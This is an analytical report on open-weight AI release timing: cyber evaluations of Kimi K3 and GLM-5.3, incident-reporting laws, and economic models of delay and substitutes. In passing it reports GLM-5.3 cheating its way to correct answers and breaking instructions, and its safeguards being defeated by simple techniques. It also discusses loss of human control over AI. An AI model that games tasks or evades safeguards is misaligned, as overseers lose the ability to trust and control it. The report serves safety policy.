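Government testers learned something about Kimi K3 in the time available, though they ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights were due for release. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

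The testers also ran K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

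K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, but by the rule of three, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%. A far lower rate would be enough for an attacker with thousands of flaws to try. UK AISI and CAISI attached a wide margin of error to K3's overall cyber rating because it rested on this one benchmark.

Eleven days was therefore long enough to get a first estimate of what K3 could do, and for Moonshot to change its plans if that estimate had been alarming. It was too short to reveal most harms that take weeks to appear, and it could not show how K3 would behave after outsiders fine-tuned it.

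### Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

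Z.ai had a specific reason for concern about GLM-5.3, whose cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training, according to its model card. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, although both models started from the same base.

Before the announcement, Z.ai had tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that these trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. The trials measured what the model could do and gave software makers flaws to fix, but they did not measure how well the model resisted misuse.

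The hold was supposed to address misuse. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, only selected security partners had access at first, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, already listed the model among Z.ai's paid subscriptions, so the trial seems to have widened during the fortnight. Z.ai said it protected against misuse by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights that people would download.

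Z.ai then released the weights around the end of August, roughly on schedule. By early September, the download page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. The model card lists results from 16 capability tests but none from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai found, what it fixed or what result would have made it wait longer.

Later tests suggest that the hold left large gaps in GLM-5.3's safeguards. A month after Z.ai released the weights, simple techniques still defeated the safeguards in most of the simulated attempts by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. Vetted partners could have caught such weaknesses in two weeks, since finding them took no special skill. Either nobody looked for them, Z.ai knew of them and released the weights anyway, or its repairs did not work.

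Independent testers mostly worked too slowly for a hold of this length. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement. On 30 October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular had run further tests and found that the model sometimes broke its instructions. CAISI had taken 22 days from the release of the weights to complete its full assessment of GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 tests show that testers can give a partial answer within a week if they have access to the hosted model. A developer that wanted a full outside assessment before publishing would probably need to allow at least three weeks, or give the testers access before the announcement.

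Two weeks was also too short to protect most organisations using the software in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws, because organisations usually take 63 days to install a fix.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Several laws and codes now require developers to report serious incidents quickly. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes as voluntary.

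| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has happened, or learning enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Becoming aware of the incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

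The California entry follows Counsel Stack's copy of the law, and the New York entry follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original RAISE Act. The two European deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to trigger the two-day deadline, and the code sets a separate deadline for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

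These reporting deadlines all start when the developer learns of the harm. If that takes 60 days, California may receive the report on day 75 and New York on day 63. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would shorten the total by only 16%, while better monitoring could save much more time.

California's 15-day reporting deadline is also longer than the windows developers have used. If a developer on Kimi K3's timetable discovered an incident on launch day, it could wait until 31 July to report it, four days after the weights were due. New York's deadline would be 19 July, early enough for officials to ask for a delay. New York's reporting period can begin when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the developer can't delay its report by investigating until it is certain.

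The short deadlines suit sudden, obvious disasters. New York's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The definition would almost always exclude frauds, ordinary break-ins and a gradual loss of doctors' skills.

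New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the ransomware operation against an estimated 62 organisations, a person approved each step, so a similar operation might not count even if it caused $2 billion in damage.

The EU code asks for some information about smaller warnings, but only after a serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reports should include patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses, if they are likely to be connected with the incident. A provider can file what it knows and record what is missing, which makes a two-day deadline practical even when the cause is unclear.

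Few developers have been subject to the American rules so far. In January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only companies publicly known to meet California's definition of a frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's first public summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Officials may share a report with other agencies sooner, but another developer monitoring its own release could wait a year to learn of an incident that should have changed its decision about widening access.

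Both states also let members of the public report incidents. Public reports matter most for open-weight models, whose developers may never discover an incident themselves. But the reporting deadline applies only to the developer, and a victim who doesn't know which model an attacker used can't report much.

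## Weighing costs and benefits that arrive at different times

A developer deciding how long to watch a model must also judge the value of waiting. Some of the harm from a release might come this month and much of the benefit years later, so the developer needs a way to compare harms and benefits that arrive at different times.

### Discounting and the evaluation period

Economists compare harms and benefits that arrive at different times by discounting, which means counting a future amount as worth less than the same amount today. At a discount rate r, an amount X that arrives in t years has a present value of Xe^(−rt). At 5% a year, a benefit of 100 is worth about 95 today if it arrives in one year, 61 if it arrives in ten years and 8 if it arrives in fifty. A harm next week counts almost in full. Discounting therefore favours caution when harms are quick and benefits slow, but the effect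 is modest over a few years.

The evaluation period, the time over which someone adds up the results, often matters more. Suppose a model's benefits accrue faster as people learn to use it, at a rate of 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) a year after t years of use, in units that could be money or years of healthy life. The rate starts at zero, reaches 39 after one year and 92 after five, and approaches 100. Suppose also the release causes a harm of 50 in its first month.

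After one year the benefits total only 21, so the release looks like a mistake. The benefits exceed the harm after about 19 months and total 316 after five years. A regulator who judged every release after one year would count all of the harm from this one and almost none of the benefit.

A short evaluation period can also flatter a release whose benefits come before its harms, as may happen with companion chatbots.

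### What a three-month delay costs

People who favour holding models back sometimes argue that little is lost by delay when benefits arrive slowly. If the benefits in this example continue for ever, their present value at a 5% discount rate is 100(1/0.05 − 1/0.55), or about 1,818. A three-month delay multiplies that by e^(−0.0125), which reduces it by about 23, or 1.2%.

That percentage is low because the benefits last so long. Their slow build-up has almost no effect on it. If the model brought the full benefit of 100 a year from the first day, the present value would be 2,000, and a three-month delay would still reduce it by 1.2%.

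Now suppose a better model replaces this one after a year, whatever the developer does. Without discounting, the benefit over the year is 21.3. A three-month delay leaves only nine months of use and reduces the benefit to 12.5, a loss of about two fifths. The loss is much more than a quarter because, while people are still learning to use a model, its total benefit grows roughly with the square of the time in use.

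| How benefits arrive | How long the model is used | Benefit without delay | Cost of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full from the first day | For ever | 2,000 | 25 (1.2%) |
| Slowly | For ever | 1,818 | 23 (1.2%) |
| In full from the first day | Until a successor arrives after one year | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| Slowly | Until a successor arrives after one year | 21.3 | 8.8 (42%) |

The figures for permanent use are discounted at 5% a year, and the others are undiscounted. Slow benefits reduce the amount lost but not the share lost, and for a short-lived model they increase the share. A developer comparing a delay with a possible harm needs the amounts, because a larger percentage can be a smaller loss, as the 42% loss is in this example compared with the 1.2% loss.

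One year may overestimate a model's useful life. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. On the same curve, a two-week hold on a model with a two-month life would eliminate about 40% of its benefit.

### Whether adoption carries over to the successor

The one-year calculation assumes that people start learning from scratch when the successor arrives. If everything they have learned carries over, delaying the first model also leaves them three months behind with the second. The cost of the delay then rises from about 9 to about 23, the same as if the first model had stayed in use forever.

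How much carries over depends on what people learned. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, separates the quality of the AI models on the market from an organisation's own capability, which includes prepared data, staff who know which tasks to give a model, and ways of checking the results. Much of this capability remains useful with the next model.

An organisation's installed system may improve less than the models available to it. Tewari, an investor, uses ρ for the share of later progress that such a system can capture without a costly rebuild. If the quality of available models rises from 1 to 3, the installed system improves only to 1.5 when ρ is 0.25, but to 2.8 when ρ is 0.9. ρ would be low for a company that has built its procedures around one model's quirks and high for one that can easily swap models. The GPT-4o users who protested in 2025 found that some of what they valued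 did not carry over to GPT-5.

Tewari's model also implies that rapid progress can lead companies to run a small pilot and postpone full deployment, because a better AI model will soon be available. If many companies would have waited anyway, they lose less from a hold than the curve suggests. But a hold that prevents even pilots takes away the learning most likely to carry over, so a developer that withholds a model's weights can reduce the loss by keeping a hosted version available. The argument is theoretical, and Tewari does not measure ρ in real companies.

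### The value of keeping the choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the theory of option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone who develops a natural area cannot restore it, while someone who preserves it can still develop it next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that if useful information may arrive in the meantime, simply comparing expected benefits makes development look too attractive, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages biases a decision towards the irreversible choice.

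Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone building a factory holds something like a financial option, and it gives up that option when it builds. Building therefore makes sense only if the factory is worth at least its construction cost plus the value of the lost option.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 100 but has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause a harm of 500. The developer can publish the weights now, wait for tests that catch 80% of flawed models, or offer a hosted version and withdraw it if the flaw appears.

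| Choice | Result if the model is safe (90%) | Result if it is flawed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait for tests, then publish if it passes | 100 | 0 if caught, −400 if missed | 82, less the cost of delay |
| Hosted release, rolled back after 10% of the harm | 100 | −50 | 85 |
| Hosted release, rolled back after 80% of the harm | 100 | −400 | 50 |

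Waiting gains 32 because the tests change what the developer does. If they catch a share s of flawed models, waiting is worth 50 + 40s before subtracting the losses from delay. If they catch nothing, or if the developer has promised to publish on a fixed date regardless of the results, waiting brings only those losses.

The value of waiting also depends on how long the model will be in use. If a delay reduces the benefit by 1.2%, waiting is worth about 81, far more than publishing now. If a successor is coming and the delay reduces the benefit by two fifths, waiting is worth only about 44, which is less than publishing now. The tests would then have to catch about 94% of flawed models to justify the wait. False alarms would reduce the value of waiting further, by another 9 in the original example if the tests also rejected one safe model in ten.

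A hosted release can be better than waiting because it brings benefits while the developer learns. If f is the share of the harm that occurs before the rollback, the hosted release is worth 90 − 50f. If delay reduces the benefit by 1.2%, hosting is better than waiting when less than about 18% of the harm occurs before the rollback. That is plausible for flattery that builds up over months, but not for an exploit that an attacker can finish within an hour.

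The table's values also hold only if the provider always notices the flaw. If it noticed only 80% of flawed models, the hosted release with a quick rollback would be worth 78 instead of 85. These calculations leave out rival models, which may make a hold pointless, and the option of giving defenders early access.

A company's option has a different value from society's because the company does not bear all of the harm. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company's releases as a choice between cheap, reversible patches and rarer, costly changes that are harder to reverse. In that model, companies publish less about performance and safety just before a major change. If real companies behave this way, outsiders get the least information when it would be most useful to them.

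### Learning by waiting or by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) argue for gradual adoption. They imagine an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have switched may then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove language models from teaching even after finding that pupils learn less.

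In this model, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 10%, and that if it is, a disaster would take two years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 4% after two years without a disaster and to about 1% after five. The best policy is to start in the sectors with the least potential for damage and widen adoption as confidence grows.

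Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. These results hold only if the potential damage is large, as the abstract of the 2024 journal version, also called *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, makes explicit.

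The result assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society learns through use. Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

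Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1, but also causes damage of 5 if the technology is harmful, and that amounts in the second period count for 90% as much. If people cannot learn whether the technology is harmful, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If they can learn this, but only by using it, and can reverse their adoption, the limit rises to about 32%. At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that the technology proves safe and can be used with confidence in the second period. That prospect is worth 0.63 today, which is more than the expected loss.

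If adoption is irreversible, learning through use favours partial adoption at first. At a 15% chance of harm, the best first-period adoption level falls from 100% without learning to about 73% with it. At a 21% chance, it rises from zero to about 47%, because a partial trial might show that wider use is worthwhile. These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's manuscript, although two of the formulas printed there do not follow from those payoffs. Gans summarises how learning changes the best speed of adoption as follows.

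| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if they start optimistic, faster if they start pessimistic |
| In a laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower if they start optimistic, no change if they start pessimistic |

The dispute is therefore about which harms people can discover without releasing the model. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology.

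Testers can measure a model's ability to build exploits without releasing the model to the public, as they did in a week with Kimi K3. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting is strong for this danger. Flattery and emotional dependence, by contrast, arise from how people respond to a model over time. A hosted trial can reveal them, and the provider can end the trial, so Gans's case for early use is strong here if the trial is small enough to limit the damage.

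In a commentary on AI regulation, Gans (2024) recommended making adoption easier to reverse. *The right way to regulate AI*, apparently a reprint in the Oman Observer, also calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both ways of learning. They consider a regulator who knows less than the company and cannot be sure how the company learns or how much harm to others it ignores. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology, which the regulator raises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose with the information it has. This stops an overly eager company from scaling up too far, while still letting a company with private evidence of danger stay below the cap.

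A regulator could apply such a cap to a hosted model, for example by limiting the number of users. No cap is possible for published weights, so the regulator would have to do all its learning before release.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a laboratory should stop building stronger models and work on safety instead. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the economist Joshua Gans.) The catastrophe at issue is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The paper is about development rather than release, but its test for whether a pause is worthwhile is useful for both.

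A short pause lowers the total risk if mA is greater than w, where m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces all later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending another month with the current model. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002. This makes mA about 0.12, far more than w, so a pause is well worth it. By month 16, the same pause would increase the risk because the current model is much more dangerous and little danger remains ahead.

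Gan also says that a later pause is better than an early one only if the extra protection from later research outweighs both the protection lost in the meantime and any increase in danger during the pause itself. Researchers may learn more from a later pause because stronger models are better to study and the findings have less time to go out of date.

If safety research is equally productive throughout and its findings stay useful, it is best to do that research first. A one-year pause at the start, with all the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best pause starts in month 9, but that pause reduces the risk by only about three percentage points more than an immediate one.

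All of this depends on safety research working. If it achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for capability research raises the risk of catastrophe by about five points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models.

The length of the evaluation period also matters. One of Gan's policies leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Over two years, they lose all of the value, because they receive nothing until month 30.

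Gan took the main inputs, including the 75%, from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a value for the productivity of safety research that matched them. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the condition is more useful than the percentages. For a finished model, the equivalent question is whether the harm prevented by another month of testing or repair would outweigh the benefits lost by waiting.

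### Bostrom's argument that delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of these deaths. If so, a three-month delay would result in about 15 million deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

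The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years, because few people die at that age. An immediate launch raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%.

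Bostrom then allows for safety research that reduces the risk each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, his formula puts the best launch date about 3.2 years away, when the risk is still almost 10%. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, launching immediately is best, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small reduction in risk.

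Bostrom's basic model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, though developing and testing treatments could still take years. Adding a ten-year lag to the example lengthens the best wait by only about two weeks because, as with the slow benefits of an ordinary model, the lag pushes back the whole stream of benefits whether they start early or late. Discounting at 3% a year has a larger effect, lengthening the wait from 3.2 years to 3.7, although discounting can shorten the wait if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

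Other assumptions matter far more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Someone who also counts future generations would regard extinction as far worse, and Bostrom's earlier work found that this view could justify very long delays. Treating all years of life as equally valuable is questionable too. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Allowing for this caution makes the best wait somewhat longer.

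In many versions of Bostrom's model, developers do best by finishing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years of final checks before deployment, because researchers can probably make the fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. When tests can reveal danger, the best plan is to choose the launch date based on the results.

Bostrom also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, moving the work to less careful developers or becoming permanent. He therefore says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

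The argument applies only weakly to most release decisions. Holding back an ordinary model for two weeks does not delay the end of ageing by two weeks, and much of the wait for a drug such as rentosertib comes from clinical trials.

### Catastrophes and averages

Expected values work well when a decision-maker faces many similar gambles and can survive the losses. Neither condition holds for catastrophes. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 100 and has a small chance of causing a harm of one million. If that chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is 10 and the release looks worthwhile, but if it is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 1,000 and the release looks reckless.

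Developers cannot run a trial to distinguish these two cases before the decision. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without one. Because a developer cannot release the same model into 300,000 separate worlds, the result of the calculation depends on a guess about that chance.

The economist Martin Weitzman described a more extreme version of this problem in 2009, in work on climate change. If the severity of outcomes grows faster than their probability falls, the expected loss may have no upper limit. The result then depends on the worst outcome the analyst is willing to include.

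Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. If developers released 50 models, each with an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 40%, even though each release's expected benefits might exceed its expected harms.

One alternative is to set a limit on the risk first and compare costs and benefits only among the options that stay within it. Gan similarly requires each policy to stay under a monthly risk ceiling and reports customers' losses separately. But a monthly ceiling of roughly 5%, like Gan's, would still allow a chance of catastrophe of up to 77% over 30 months. The limit should therefore cover the whole period of danger.

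A limit also needs a reasonable estimate of the risk, because a rule against every conceivable catastrophe would forbid both releasing a model and holding it back. For example, a hold just before a pandemic might delay a model that could have helped design a vaccine.

### Harms that people see and benefits that they miss

Drug regulators can err by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one, but the public usually sees only the first kind of mistake. Thalidomide, a sedative that many countries allowed in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and everyone could see who had been harmed. If a regulator instead spends two unnecessary years reviewing a good drug, some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can say which ones. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a bad approval than a delay.

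The same problem affects inventions that are never made, because patients cannot complain about the lack of a medical implant that nobody invented. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after their makers faced the prospect of wider legal liability.

Officials deciding on AI releases may face similar incentives. The US government, for example, took 18 days to lift its order against Claude Fable 5. If officials had allowed the model's use during those 18 days and an attacker had used it, they would have faced blame. The software flaws that defenders failed to find without the model would be much harder to identify.

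Companies often have the opposite bias, because they earn money from a release while other people bear much of the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies can adopt a risky technology too quickly for this reason. Because the direction of the error depends partly on who makes the decision, a reviewer should look hardest for harms to outsiders when a company plans to release a model, and for lost benefits when a government orders one withheld.

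The comparison with drugs has limits. Patients take a drug for their own benefit, and most of its side effects fall on them, while the victims of AI misuse may never have used the model. A regulator can also take a dangerous drug off the market and expect the remaining supply to run out, but copies of a model's weights last indefinitely.

A developer or regulator can make forgone benefits more visible by estimating them before holding back a release. It could list the groups that would go without access, such as hospitals that need their own copy of the model or security teams searching for flaws, and estimate what each group would lose per month. Afterwards, it could compare those estimates with what happened, just as it would investigate a harm.

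## What waiting achieves when similar models exist

A developer that considers what would be lost by delaying a release should also consider how much harm the delay would prevent. Waiting delays people who would misuse a model only if they lack a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them much the same capability. The argument for gradual release assumes that waiting delays such people in general.

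### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) put this idea at the centre of the debate about open-weight models. Earlier researchers had shown that a language model could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. The same information was already on the internet, so the finding did not show that the model added any danger.

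Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. The analyst next looks for evidence that open-weight models add to that risk, judges how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, but did not conclude that those studies were wrong.

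"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, found that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. It found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, and many of these generators ran on a phone or laptop. The finding about software flaws assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks weaker now that models can build working exploits within hours.

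An analyst has to make the comparison separately for each kind of actor, because their substitutes differ. A state agency may be able to steal a model's weights or develop its own attack tools. A criminal group can rent a model through a reseller, and a bored teenager will use whatever is free. A hospital's security team cannot lawfully use stolen weights and may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside server. The same release might save the state agency a week of work and give the teenager an ability they could not get elsewhere.

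The baseline also matters. An attacker can use a closed model as a substitute only if it gives harmful help, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. If so, an unskilled attacker would find a hosted Claude model a poor substitute, though a more skilled one might still get past its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with some of Fable 5's.

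Kapoor and colleagues say that marginal risk alone cannot settle a release decision, because it leaves out the added benefits and any dangers that nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison made on the day of release does not rule out later harm, because people keep fine-tuning the model.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most obvious substitute for a closed model is an open-weight model of similar ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

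AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding flaws, taking programs apart and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight were for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

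AISI also ran both models on the simulated company network that government testers later used for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had never led the field. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

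The open-weight models were also cheaper, which helps attackers who want to try many targets. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Later cyber estimates do not show the lag continuing to shrink. In October, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and found that the lag depended on whether the test questions were public.

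| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *how far behind are open models*, public tests | Mixed abilities | 4 to 6 months |
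| *how far behind are open models*, private tests | Mixed abilities | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is. The figure from private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults in the setup can lower the scores.

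All these figures give the age of the closed models that open-weight models have now caught up with, which does not predict when open-weight models will match today's best. In the spring, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and declined to say how soon open-weight models would repeat them. In under five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but by then the closed models were moving ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

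The lag also depends on whether one counts a first success or reliable success. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack on AISI's simpler network. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, but in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in longer operations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the closed models' remaining lead mainly to reliability and efficiency, and less to knowledge of hacking.

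### Why an attacker's wait differs from the lag

When two release dates are five months apart, some attackers may wait less than five months. A spy agency that steals a closed model's weights may have them before the public release. A criminal with a stolen account and a working jailbreak also does not need to wait for an open-weight version.

Other attackers wait longer than the lag, because a model they can download may still be too big for them to run. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards match the leading models from a year or less earlier. Attackers also need time to connect a model to their tools and learn where it fails.

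Many criminals may have little use for a better model. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria argues that opportunistic attackers still make good money from flaws that are years old. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) found plenty of evidence that criminals were using AI to write scam messages and copy websites, but little evidence that they routinely used it to attack previously unknown flaws. That was in September, before the attacks on PHP.

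A hold delays a person until the hold ends or the person finds a substitute, whichever comes first. If a developer withholds a model for a year and a criminal group finds a substitute after five months, the hold delays that group by five months. For the remaining seven months, it delays only people who still have no substitute, including some defenders.

### Commey's model of who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get, so there are more of them when access is easy. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

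Nobody can know in advance when a group will find a substitute, so Commey treats the time as random. Each group has a rate λ (lambda), and its average wait is 1/λ years. The waits follow an exponential distribution, like the detection delays in the monitoring example. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. For example, if theft and a rival's release would each take two years on average, each has a rate of 0.5. Their combined rate is 1, so the average wait is one year.

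In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year, or after about 1.05 years on average. Defenders do so at a rate of 0.70, or after about 1.43 years. Holding a model back for h years delays a group with rate λ by (1 − e^(−λh))/λ years on average, so a one-year hold delays the attackers by 7.7 months and the defenders by 8.6 months. If attackers needed only three months on average to find a substitute, the same hold would delay them by 2.9 months.

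Withholding therefore delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey shows that this remains true after discounting, and also looks at it from the other side by asking how much an immediate release adds. If a model is worth q to a group, release raises that group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt),

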